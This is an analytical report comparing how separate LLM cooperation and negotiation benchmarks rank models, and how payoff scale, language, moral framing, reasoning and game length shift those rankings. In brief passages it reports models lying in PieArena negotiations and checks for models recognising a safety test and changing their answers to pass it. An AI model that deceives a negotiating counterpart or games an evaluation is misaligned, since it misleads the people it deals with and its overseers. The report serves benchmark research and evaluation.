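The average correlation between the models' curves is near zero, so a change of scale affects each model's score differently. If the curves rose and fell together by similar amounts, a new scale would leave the order about the same. Instead, a ranking taken at one scale includes an unknown increase or decrease in each model's score, and the order holds at other scales only where the gaps between models are larger than these shifts.

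Across the 45 pairs of payoff factors, the model rankings at the two factors have an average ρ of 0.61. The order is identical at factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10, but the ranking at 0.01 correlates negatively with that order (ρ = -0.3). Most of the instability comes from Grok, and without it the average ρ rises to 0.83. A ranking based on payoffs between 1 and 10 is a fair guide to other games with payoffs in that range, but it could mislead someone whose agents trade in fractions of a cent.

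The cause is unclear. Models may process decimals differently from whole numbers, and the interrogation story stays the same as the penalties grow. The effect can appear without any history of play. In the first round, when Grok had seen only the instructions, its cooperation varied by 76 points across the factors.

The language of the prompt also changes the ranking. At the baseline penalties, Claude cooperated 69 per cent of the time in Chinese, 44 per cent in English and 26 per cent in Vietnamese, which put it second, fourth and last of the five models. The rank correlation (ρ) between English and Chinese is only 0.2. Part of this may come from a flaw in the test, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts list penalties but then ask the player to maximise its reward. The English and Vietnamese prompts don't have this flaw, and their rankings are closer (ρ = 0.8).

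Each player also received one line about its character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and the rates in the table average over the two. Separating them gives two very different rankings:

| Model | Told it is cooperative | Told it is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60% | 61% |
| Grok 4.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 35% |
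| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 80% |

The two rankings have a ρ of -0.1. Qwen's reversal may come from the game's story, in which a "cooperative" suspect could be one who cooperates with the police. Han and colleagues consider this the most likely reading. If so, Qwen's place in the ranking depends on how it understands one ambiguous word. The ambiguity alone doesn't explain why all five models cooperated more at the two smallest factors when the prompt described them as selfish, since Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger factors.

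### Moral wording and the threat of elimination

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) keeps the payoff structure and changes what the choices mean. Its test, MoralSim, contains two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each with one neutral setting and three moral ones. In the moral settings, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, rival AI companies can misuse private data, or rival manufacturers can use a harmful production process. In the data setting, a company that alone violates its users' privacy wins 75 per cent of new users. If both do, watchdogs notice and the market shrinks.

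The opponent was a program that always cooperated or always defected. In half the set-ups, the game ended early for a model whose payoff fell below a threshold. The researchers ran each of the 32 set-ups with five random seeds and gave the models no explicit goal. The survival column in the table shows how often a model stayed above the threshold in rounds where a wrong choice could have eliminated it.

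| Model | Cooperation, neutral wording | Cooperation, moral wording | Survival, moral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 72.0% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 98.9% |
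| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100% |

With moral wording, average cooperation rose from 17 to 41 per cent, but the ranking of the models hardly changed (ρ = 0.91). Cooperation rose by 48 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Qwen. The models that already cooperated more mostly gained more, so the gaps widened. The wording also separated GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama, which were almost tied without it.

These figures average over both games, both opponents and the presence or absence of a threshold, which hides differences between conditions. Backmann and colleagues report that the type of game, some of the moral stories and, for some models, the opponent's behaviour were strongly associated with cooperation. They also found that some models were more consistent than others across these conditions. The figure of 0.91 therefore probably overstates how stable a ranking from one game against one opponent would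 be.

In MoralSim, moral wording made most models cooperate even when cooperating got them eliminated. GPT-4o avoided elimination in every risky round under neutral wording but in only 54 per cent of them under moral wording. Ranking the models by survival nearly reverses their ranking by cooperation (ρ = -0.93). A high survival rate in MoralSim means that a model protected its own payoff, whereas in GovSim, the fishing test, it means that a group restrained itself and the lake lasted. Two benchmarks that both report survival rates could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders.

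In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave the dictator game to open-weight models, most of them with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most models offered close to an equal split, but the models kept more for themselves when the researchers removed the social meaning by presenting the same choice as a currency exchange. The shift was in a consistent direction, so it looks like a change in the overall level of giving rather than in the models' ranking. A ranking from the original wording would contain little information anyway, because most models made similar offers.

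### Partners, last rounds and punishments

In *CoopEval*, nearly every recent model defected in the plain one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would choose differently if told how similar the two players were, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. They collected ten answers from each of nine models at each level.

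Similarity to its partner can matter to a selfish player. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Both players are about to defect. If one considers cooperating and believes that its partner will make the same switch with probability *b*, it expects 2*b* points from switching and 1 from staying. Switching is better for it when *b* is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It holds under evidential decision theory, because a player's choice is evidence of what the partner will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the partner's choice.

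Without a similarity score, GPT-4o cooperated some of the time and the other eight models almost never did. At 100 per cent similarity, six of those eight always cooperated, while GPT-4o still chose more or less at random. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any level. In its reasoning, it treated the partner as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence. The ranking changed a great deal, but the new one mostly measures which decision theory a model follows. Every model gave self-interest important weight, and hardly any of the written reasoning mentioned the two players' joint welfare.

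A small change to the prompt altered how Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores. In the first experiment, its cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent and fell to zero above that. In a second experiment, the prompt also named the benchmark from which the score supposedly came. Claude's cooperation then rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60 per cent similarity onwards, even when the benchmark consisted of random coin tosses. There were ten answers per level, so the 70 per cent figure is imprecise, but noise can't explain the change from never cooperating above 80 per cent similarity to cooperating most of the time.

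Benchmarks also differ in what they tell models about when the game ends. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one another and against copies of themselves. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting in the last round of each game.

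With a known ending, GPT-5's score fell from 100 per cent to 90, while the other four models stayed at 100. This broke a tie without reversing any order. The scores show a ceiling effect, the opposite of the floor effect in *CoopEval*. GPT-5's lower score doesn't obviously make it the worst partner, since it may have been the only model to identify the advantage of defecting in a known last round.

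The tied models had different strategies. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible result of the previous round. After mutual defection, Claude tried cooperating again all 50 times, Llama 28 times, Gemini 21 times and GPT-4o never. The models look identical against a partner that never makes a mistake, but a single mistake by the partner would soon separate them.

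Adding one sentence to the prompt also separated the models. When told "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected. Llama cooperated until the other side defected, and GPT-5 tended to repeat a move after a good result and change it after a bad one. Claude and Llama would therefore tie in a benchmark with a neutral prompt but finish far apart in one that tells players to maximise their points, as *CoopEval* does.

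Changing the rules can also affect some models more than others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 11 models with the option to pay to punish each other. Contributions fell the furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment (ρ = -0.84), while two Qwen3 models never punished anyone and their contributions didn't change. Ranking the 11 by contributions would probably give a different order with the punishment option than without it, although that depends on how far apart they were to begin with.

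### Reasoning switched on

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four developers. Each model made 100 decisions in each of six one-shot games, three about cooperation and three about punishment. The results below are for the cooperation games, and show the share of the money given away in the dictator game and the rate of cooperation in the other two.

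| Model | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

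The reasoning version cooperated less in all 12 comparisons, but the drops were so uneven that the models' ranking changed too. Without reasoning, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models had cooperation rates within five points of each other in the prisoner's dilemma. With reasoning, Anthropic's Claude stayed at 96 per cent, while the other two fell to 16 and 3 per cent.

In the same table, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game agree closely across the eight models (ρ = 0.88). The dictator game agrees less with the public goods game (0.60) and only weakly with the prisoner's dilemma (0.29). For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half its money in the dictator game but almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

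Ranking the models by how often they punish gives yet another order. In one game the victim of a selfish act can pay to punish the culprit. GPT-4o did so in 13 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.0 Flash in all of them, although the two cooperated equally often. Among the six OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models, ρ between cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and punishing in this game is 0.03. Reasoning reduced punishment in the OpenAI and Google models, but in the DeepSeek and Claude models it increased or reduced punishment depending on the game.

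Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself reason through the public goods decision in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 per cent with no extra steps to 33 per cent with 15. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and they were not neutral. In one example, the last of five was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

A second study supports the same conclusion but complicates the explanation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every player joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one without that option. Players then contributed up to 20 tokens to their group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the group shared it. Punishing cost one token and took three from the target.

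The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and never 5 or less. The five reasoning entrants averaged between 5.4 and 12.6, and 69 per cent of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or less. But three of those entrants were o3-mini at different reasoning settings. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so more reasoning went with more cooperation. Its contributions were still uneven at the high setting, where 66 per cent were 15 tokens or more, 30 per cent were 5 or less, and the average varied a lot.

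At the high setting, o3-mini also earned the least of the nine entrants. Its 37 tokens per round were less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains this, because each punishment removes four tokens from the two players combined. This version would rank first among the reasoning models by contributions but last by earnings. Across all nine entrants, the two rankings have a correlation (ρ) of 0.42.

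### Why a larger study found no effect of reasoning

Kumar and colleagues ran six group games on 41 open-weight models and found almost no effect. The full regression in their appendix gives a coefficient of 0.021 with an interval from -0.067 to 0.110, so it doesn't establish an effect in either direction. In Li and Shirado's data, cooperation fell by an average of 45 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 51 in the public goods game, drops that are probably too large to be due to chance.

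In Weakest-Link, a model that reasons its way to self-interest has no incentive to reduce its effort if the others keep theirs high. In the common-pool game, almost no group came near the best joint outcome, so there was little room to do worse. A single coefficient for all six games would average a fall in one with a rise or no change in another. The scoring adds to the differences between games, because measuring distance from the joint optimum counts too much generosity as a failure in some games, while a cooperation rate never does.

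The studies also tested different models. The largest falls in Li and Shirado's study were in proprietary OpenAI and Google models, which a study of open-weight models can't include. Those comparisons were also between separate models, such as GPT-4o and o1, which may differ in their training in ways that affect cooperation directly, as well as in how long they reason. Where the same model ran with reasoning on and off, or at different settings, cooperation fell less or rose. Claude's fell by 4 and 6 points in the two dilemmas, and o3-mini contributed more.

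Differences in training are therefore the better explanation for most of the gap, although GPT-4o's fall under step-by-step prompting is an exception. This explanation also fits Affonso's finding that the developer accounts for more of the variance in cooperation than reasoning ability does. Claude with extended thinking cooperated far more often than DeepSeek-V3 did without it.

### The reliability of a single score

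Rerunning one of these tests with the same prompt would give nearly the same score. In the payoff experiment, each rate in the first table comes from 200 games and is accurate to within about five points. But a buyer needs to know whether the score would change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt.

Han and colleagues published an analysis of variance that allows a rough estimate. It splits the differences between cooperation rates into a part that belongs to the model in general and parts that belong to the model's reaction to a particular scale or language. If the scales and languages are a fair sample of what a benchmark designer might choose, the variance between models' general levels is 0.0208. The variance of their individual reactions is 0.0105 for language and 0.0092 for scale, with 0.0064 left over for combinations of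 the two and noise. The reliability of a score taken at one scale in one language is then

0.0208 / (0.0208 + 0.0105 + 0.0092 + 0.0064) = 0.44.

Two benchmarks with this reliability would correlate at only about 0.44 under the attenuation formula, even if they measured the same trait. A comparison of 25 models would barely detect a correlation of that size. A weak correlation between two single-condition benchmarks is therefore poor evidence against a general cooperative disposition, and no evidence for one.

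The estimate of 0.44 is uncertain. It comes from five models, and Grok's extreme reaction to small payoffs lowers it. But it leaves out most of the other changes described above, including the opponent, a known last round and an instruction to maximise points, and it averages over two character descriptions that produced nearly unrelated rankings when used separately.

By the same calculation, averaging a score over ten scales in one language raises its reliability to 0.63, and averaging over ten scales and five languages raises it to 0.87. The high agreement in MoralSim fits this, since each of its two scores combines at least eight set-ups.

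A model's average cooperation rate still doesn't show how predictable it is. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok cooperated at similar average rates in the payoff experiment, 75 and 71 per cent, but Gemini's rate varied by 19 percentage points across the ten scales and Grok's by 64. Someone relying on an agent in unfamiliar situations would have good reason to prefer Gemini much more strongly than the averages suggest.

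Averaging across models also hides sensitivity. The average rate of all five models varied by only 15 points across the scales, while the typical model varied by 25.

Even a score that stays stable across conditions applies only to the version tested, since cooperation rates often change sharply between releases. Retesting each new version needn't be expensive. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including a sixth model, the pilot and the failed runs.

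## Comparing rankings published by separate benchmarks

When Han and colleagues changed the size of the payoffs and the language of one game, their ranking of models changed noticeably. Benchmarks built by separate teams differ in nearly everything, including the games, wording, opponents, number of rounds and scoring. A buyer who wants to use a model's high rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another needs to know how closely the two rankings agree.

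No paper or leaderboard appears to have published a figure for how closely the rankings from separate cooperation or negotiation benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues come closest with their comparison of 56 benchmarks, but they left out multi-turn tasks. *GENSTRAT* correlates rankings across different games, all built by one team with the same software. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* repeats selected GovSim experiments and doesn't compare GovSim with another benchmark. Cobben and colleagues compare their GT-HarmBench scenarios with eight earlier sets of games, but only by size and design, not by which models do well.

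Enough models appear in more than one published table for a rough comparison. All the rank correlations between benchmarks below were calculated for this report from the papers' published scores.

### Rules and shared models

Four rules keep the comparison fair:

- Only the exact same model version counts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini are different models, and so are DeepSeek V3 and V3.2.
- The reasoning setting should be the same in both tests.
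- All scores should run in the same direction, so that a higher number means more cooperation or a larger joint gain.
- Two benchmarks need at least five models in common for a coefficient.

The second rule is the hardest to apply. Affonso lists thinking as switched off for every model in the table below except DeepSeek R1, but Cobben and colleagues analysed written reasoning from both Claude models, so the settings may not match. Affonso also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, and using that score instead would not change any of the results. DeepSeek has released updates of V3 and R1 under the same names, so the first rule may not hold for those two models.

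The table shows every model in at least two of five benchmarks. The GT-HarmBench score is the share of scenarios in which two copies of a model reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. The MoralSim results come from the neutral versions of Backmann and colleagues' morally worded dilemmas. The PieArena score is the joint surplus that two copies of a model create in a job negotiation without scaffolding. The last column gives a model's rank among the six *CoopEval* entrants by points earned when the game repeats.

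| Model | 38-game battery, cooperation | GT-HarmBench | MoralSim, cooperation | PieArena, joint surplus | *CoopEval*, place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 0.87 | – | 80.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 0.79 | – | 82.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 0.63 | – | – | 1 and 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0.46 | – | 95.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | – | – | 80.5% | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | – | 32.8% | – | – |
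| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | – | 0.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | – | 5.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | – | 17.8% | 75.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 0.81 | 19.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.59 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.76 | 20.1% | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.63 | – | 92.4% | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 0.35 | – | 84.2% | – |
| Qwen3 30B | – | 0.33 | – | – | 5 |

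### How far the rankings agree

Five pairs of benchmarks share at least five models.

| Benchmarks compared | Shared models | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Battery and GT-HarmBench | 7 | 0.50 |
| Battery and PieArena | 5 | 0.30 |
| GT-HarmBench and *CoopEval* | 5 | 0.10 |
| Battery and MoralSim | 5 | 0.00 |
| GT-HarmBench and PieArena | 5 | -0.70 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. With seven models, ρ has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and with five, the rankings have to match perfectly or be exactly reversed. The 95 per cent interval around 0.50 runs from about -0.4 to 0.9. A random order of five models would give a ρ of -0.70 or lower about 12 per cent of the time. The positive correlations are also about as high as expected from two tests of the same trait if each has a reliability near 0.44, the estimate for a single test condition in the payoff experiment.

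The uncertainty comes mainly from how few models the benchmarks have in common, not from chance variation within GT-HarmBench. When Cobben and colleagues reran 13 models five times on a sample of scenarios, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

The rank correlation with MoralSim is zero because GPT-4o Mini is first of the five models in both benchmarks and the other four are in exactly opposite orders. MoralSim's ranking is much closer to the one from Li and Shirado's one-shot games, although the two share only four models, one fewer than the rule requires. In both, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma or the neutral dilemmas, followed by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24.

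Comparing developers instead of models is an unreliable way to fill the gaps, even though Affonso found that the developer predicts cooperation best. Cobben and colleagues also report a consistent order of developers, with Anthropic first, then Meta and OpenAI, and then Google, DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's model family) and Grok. In the battery, Anthropic is again first, but Alibaba is second and Meta last. Among the six developers in both, ρ is -0.09, and without Anthropic it is -0.90. The two studies tested different models from most of these companies, so this isn't a fair test of the developers.

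### Agreement with the wrong games

If the battery's cooperation rate measures willingness to cooperate, its ranking should agree most with the one from GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, where a player always gives something up by cooperating. It should agree less with the rankings from the two kinds of coordination game, where nobody gains by betraying the other player. In the plain kind, players only need to choose the same option. In the battle of the sexes, both want to agree, but each prefers a different option. The table compares the battery's ranking of the seven shared models with each game's ranking.

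| GT-HarmBench game | ρ with the battery's cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0.95 |
| Chicken | 0.82 |
| Coordination | 0.65 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.36 |
| Stag hunt | 0.36 |

The order is close to the opposite of what convergent and discriminant validity require. In the three games that match the battery best, a purely selfish player often does well by accommodating the other side. GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Llama 3.3 70B are in the bottom half of the battery and score lowest in the battle of the sexes and plain coordination. These three are probably the weakest of the seven models in general ability, so the proxy account would explain the pattern.

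The evidence for that is weak. In chicken, five of the seven models score between 0.87 and 0.92, so small chance differences decide much of their order. Choosing the highest of five correlations after seeing them all also exaggerates the strength of the relationship. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between the usual measures of capability and their overall score across 15 models. A study that ran both benchmarks on 30 or 40 models could settle the question with a partial correlation.

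### Claude models in dilemmas and negotiations

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first of the seven shared models in both the battery and GT-HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second in one and third in the other. The correlation of 0.50 between the two rankings depends on these two models. Among the other five, it falls to -0.10, or to -0.50 if only GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas are counted.

In one of those dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to commit to verifiable limits on weapons that can kill without human confirmation or to speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of such scenarios and Grok in 2 per cent. Cobben and colleagues found little sign that Opus had recognised a safety test and given the approved answer. They had another model check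 the reasoning of ten of the models they tested for signs of recognising a test and changing behaviour to pass it, and it found such signs in no more than 2 per cent of any model's samples.

In PieArena, Claude Opus 4.5 created significantly less joint surplus than the business students, while Gemini 3 Pro, which did badly in GT-HarmBench, created significantly more. Both benchmarks used the same model versions and paired each model with a copy of itself, so differences in version or opponent don't explain the conflicting results.

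Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma requires a sacrifice, whereas even a selfish negotiator has reason to find good trades. Opus caught up with the students when Zhu and colleagues added scaffolding, so a model can be willing to cooperate and still miss a good trade.

Ranking models by the share of the surplus they take from other models gives a different result. Opus finished eleventh and Sonnet twelfth of 13 when they negotiated only the price of a repair job. Among the five models that PieArena shares with GT-HarmBench, the correlation between cooperating in GT-HarmBench and taking a large share in PieArena's price negotiations is -0.80. The correlation with cooperating in the battery is also -0.80 among the five models that PieArena shares with it. If taking less counts as cooperative, the rankings agree fairly well.

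That conflicts with Affonso's conclusion that cooperation and aggressiveness in bargaining are independent. But the two groups of five share three models, so the second figure does not independently confirm the first. In the job offer, the correlations change sign, to 0.50 and 0.90, and Opus took the largest share of all 13 models. The simplest reading is that the Claude models concede on price but do well when there are several issues to trade, so their bargaining rank depends on the type of negotiation.

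Grok 4.1 Fast is the least cooperative of the models shared by GT-HarmBench and PieArena, but it belongs to one of the families that lied least in PieArena. It also closed deals most often, in 96.5 per cent of its negotiations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in about 32 per cent of cases. A buyer who wants a trustworthy negotiator might care more about how often a model lies and closes deals than about how it plays the prisoner's dilemma.

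### Google's models and the last round

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time in the battery, more often than 19 of the other 24 models. In GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, copies of Gemini 3 Pro cooperated with each other in only 9 per cent of scenarios, and copies of Gemini 3 Flash did so in 18 per cent.

The number of rounds explains most of this. GT-HarmBench presents each scenario once, while most of the battery's cooperation games last ten rounds, and the prompt includes that number. In the battery, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and never in the last. A one-shot game, like a last round, has no later rounds to gain from, so Gemini's 9 per cent in GT-HarmBench fits its behaviour in the battery well.

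Affonso reports last-round cooperation for four of the seven shared models, and they fall in the same order as in GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, where the scores are Claude Opus 4.5 (0.98), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75), GPT-5 Nano (0.49) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.09). The last two can't really be ranked in Affonso's battery, because both cooperated in practically no last rounds. Using the last round improves the match mainly by moving Gemini 3 Pro from third place to joint last, since GT-HarmBench also ranks it last.

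*CoopEval* reports a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected in the plain one-shot dilemmas, but its two entries ranked first and second when the same partners played repeatedly. The Gemini 3 models seem to cooperate when it benefits them, and they do so in three benchmarks by separate teams. The rankings conflict because each benchmark tests a different part of that behaviour. Of all the conflicts, this is the clearest case of a real and stable difference between models that a single cooperation rate would miss.

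The two Gemini models do differ in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.85, tied for the highest of the 15 models, while Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.31.

### Stories, bare payoffs and Llama 3.3

The last round doesn't explain the difference in GPT-5 Nano's results. Its copies cooperated in 49 per cent of GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, but the model almost never cooperated in any round of the battery. The wording is probably the reason, because GT-HarmBench presents the dilemmas as stories without numbers, while the battery gives points for lettered options.

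Cobben and colleagues tested this by adding the numerical payoffs to their stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the rate of socially best outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. So showing the payoffs changes the order of the models and moves GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano down towards their places in the battery.

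When GT-HarmBench removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, about 91 per cent of the time on average. That is close to what Tewolde and colleagues found in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games. The two benchmarks therefore agree on how much models cooperate once their formats match, but cooperation is then so rare that there is little difference between models to rank. *CoopEval*'s plain games distinguish only GPT-4o, which cooperates more than the others. GT-HarmBench confirms this difference, since GPT-4o has the highest prisoner's dilemma score there of the five models the benchmarks share. The correlation in the table is low (0.10) partly because of scoring by points, since GPT-4o loses points by cooperating with models that don't.

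Llama 3.3 70B's rankings are the hardest to reconcile. It ranks second of 15 models in GT-HarmBench and 21st of 25 in the battery, though both benchmarks tested the same version. In the battery, it cooperated less often after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. These two rates are based on 1,157 and 1,957 moves, so the difference between them is unlikely to be noise.

The wording of GT-HarmBench's stories explains more of the difference than Llama's opponents do. The stories make one option sound responsible, and adding payoffs to them made no difference to Llama. In MoralSim, moral wording more than doubled Llama's cooperation rate. Llama's opponents in the battery included programs and other models as well as its own copies, but this can't explain much, because a model that cooperates with strangers in one-shot dilemmas should at least cooperate after a partner has done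 so.

That explanation is incomplete, because Llama also cooperates in plain games. Pal and colleagues had it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with a neutral prompt, and it cooperated in every round, including the last. The battery's ten-round prisoner's dilemmas are nearly the same game, but in the battery Llama cooperated in about a fifth of rounds whatever happened. Its cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 9.9 points from one play to the next, against 35.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that responds to its partner should vary a lot when some partners always cooperate and others always defect, so Llama may not have been following the game.

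The way the battery labels the options may be one cause of Llama's low cooperation rate. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter for cooperation may be J in one round and F in the next, though the main text mentions only changes in the order of the two options. If the letters do switch, a model has to reinterpret the history every round. But a model that copied its own last letter would cooperate about half the time, and Llama cooperated only about a fifth of the time, so copying can't fully explain the result. Llama's low rate in the battery most likely still reflects how it handles that prompt more than how it tends to treat partners.

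Gemini 2.0 Flash shows an even larger gap. It cooperated almost always in Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas, but 8.3 per cent of the time in the battery. Its opponents' moves can't be the reason, because it cooperated in only 12.8 per cent of the battery's first rounds, before it had seen any. DeepSeek V3 and R1, the other two models that both studies tested, cooperated more in the battery. Their rates were 31.0 and 36.6 per cent there and almost zero in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, so the two studies put the three models in opposite orders.

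### Small models in a large tournament

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* covers the most models, with more than 100 playing about 10,000 repeated games in a round robin, or roughly two per pair. Within the same model series, smaller models defected more than larger ones. Kumar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Weakest-Link, where three small models made nearly the maximum effort and three larger ones made less.

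The battery's results support the tournament's. Cooperation rose with each step from GPT-4.1 Nano through GPT-4.1 Mini to the full GPT-4.1, and from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the larger Claude models. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than GPT-5 Mini, and the two Gemini 3 models cooperated equally. (Size here means product tier, since the companies don't publish these models' sizes.) GT-HarmBench's results are mixed. In its prisoner's dilemmas, the larger model cooperated more in the GPT-5 and Claude lines but less in the Gemini 3 and Qwen3 lines.

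Weakest-Link is the exception, mainly because making a high effort there isn't a sacrifice once everyone else does the same. The three small models may also choose high numbers regardless of what the numbers represent, which wouldn't affect their choices in a game with two options, such as the tournament's. Kumar and colleagues also drew their examples from different families, with Qwen and Gemma among the small models and OLMo, Llama and Phi among the larger ones, so differences between the two groups could reflect developer as well as size, whereas the tournament compares models within a series.

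The tournament ranks models by success, not cooperation. The correlation between defection rate and win rate was below 0.5, so differences in defection account for less than a quarter of the variation in win rate. GLM-4.5 finished in the top 15 while cooperating a lot, often by persuading opponents to draw.

### GovSim and the donor game

Two early studies with groups of models also appear to conflict. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of copies of the same model play the donor game. A donor gives up some of its resources, and the recipient gains more than the donor loses. Donors can see how recipients have recently treated others, so generous agents can build a reputation that gets them help later. The most successful agents survive into the next generation, and new agents learn from them.

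Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude groups raised their scores further by doing so. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' fishing test from the same year, GPT-4o came first, with one more surviving run than Claude 3 Opus.

GPT-4o is the only model in both rankings, so a rank correlation can't be calculated. The results don't contradict each other, because GPT-4o can rank last among three strong models and still rank first in a group where more than half the models emptied the lake almost immediately. The rankings also include different Claude models, and a gap of one run in 15 wouldn't show that GPT-4o is better than Claude 3 Opus even at GovSim.

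If there is a real difference, the games' rules probably explain it. GovSim's agents can agree on a limit before they fish again, which reduced overuse. In the donor game, cooperating means helping another agent based on its record, even though that agent may never repay the help directly. *CoopEval*'s reputation rules are the closest recent equivalent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished one place above GPT-4o under both versions of those rules, but the rankings were too unreliable to support this explanation.

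### Comparing decisions instead of ranks

A rank correlation reduces thousands of decisions to one number per model and benchmark, so Desai and colleagues also used a method that keeps the individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models to 80 per cent of the answers. One assigned each language model a single level of the underlying trait across both benchmarks, and the other assigned it a separate level for each. They compared how well the two statistical models predicted the remaining answers. If one level predicts as well as two, the benchmarks may measure the same thing.

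The method would suit cooperation games with two options, since each choice is either cooperative or not. GT-HarmBench has 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios, and Affonso has published every decision in the battery. Repeated games would need care, because the method treats answers as independent and a player's choice in round five depends on round four. Using only first-round choices would avoid this but would discard the evidence on reciprocity.

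But more decisions can't make up for having only seven models in common. It would be better to run the existing benchmarks on one list of models, with the same versions and reasoning settings. Cost is not much of an obstacle, as Affonso spent $1,950 running the whole 38-game battery on 25 models, more than half of it on Anthropic's models.
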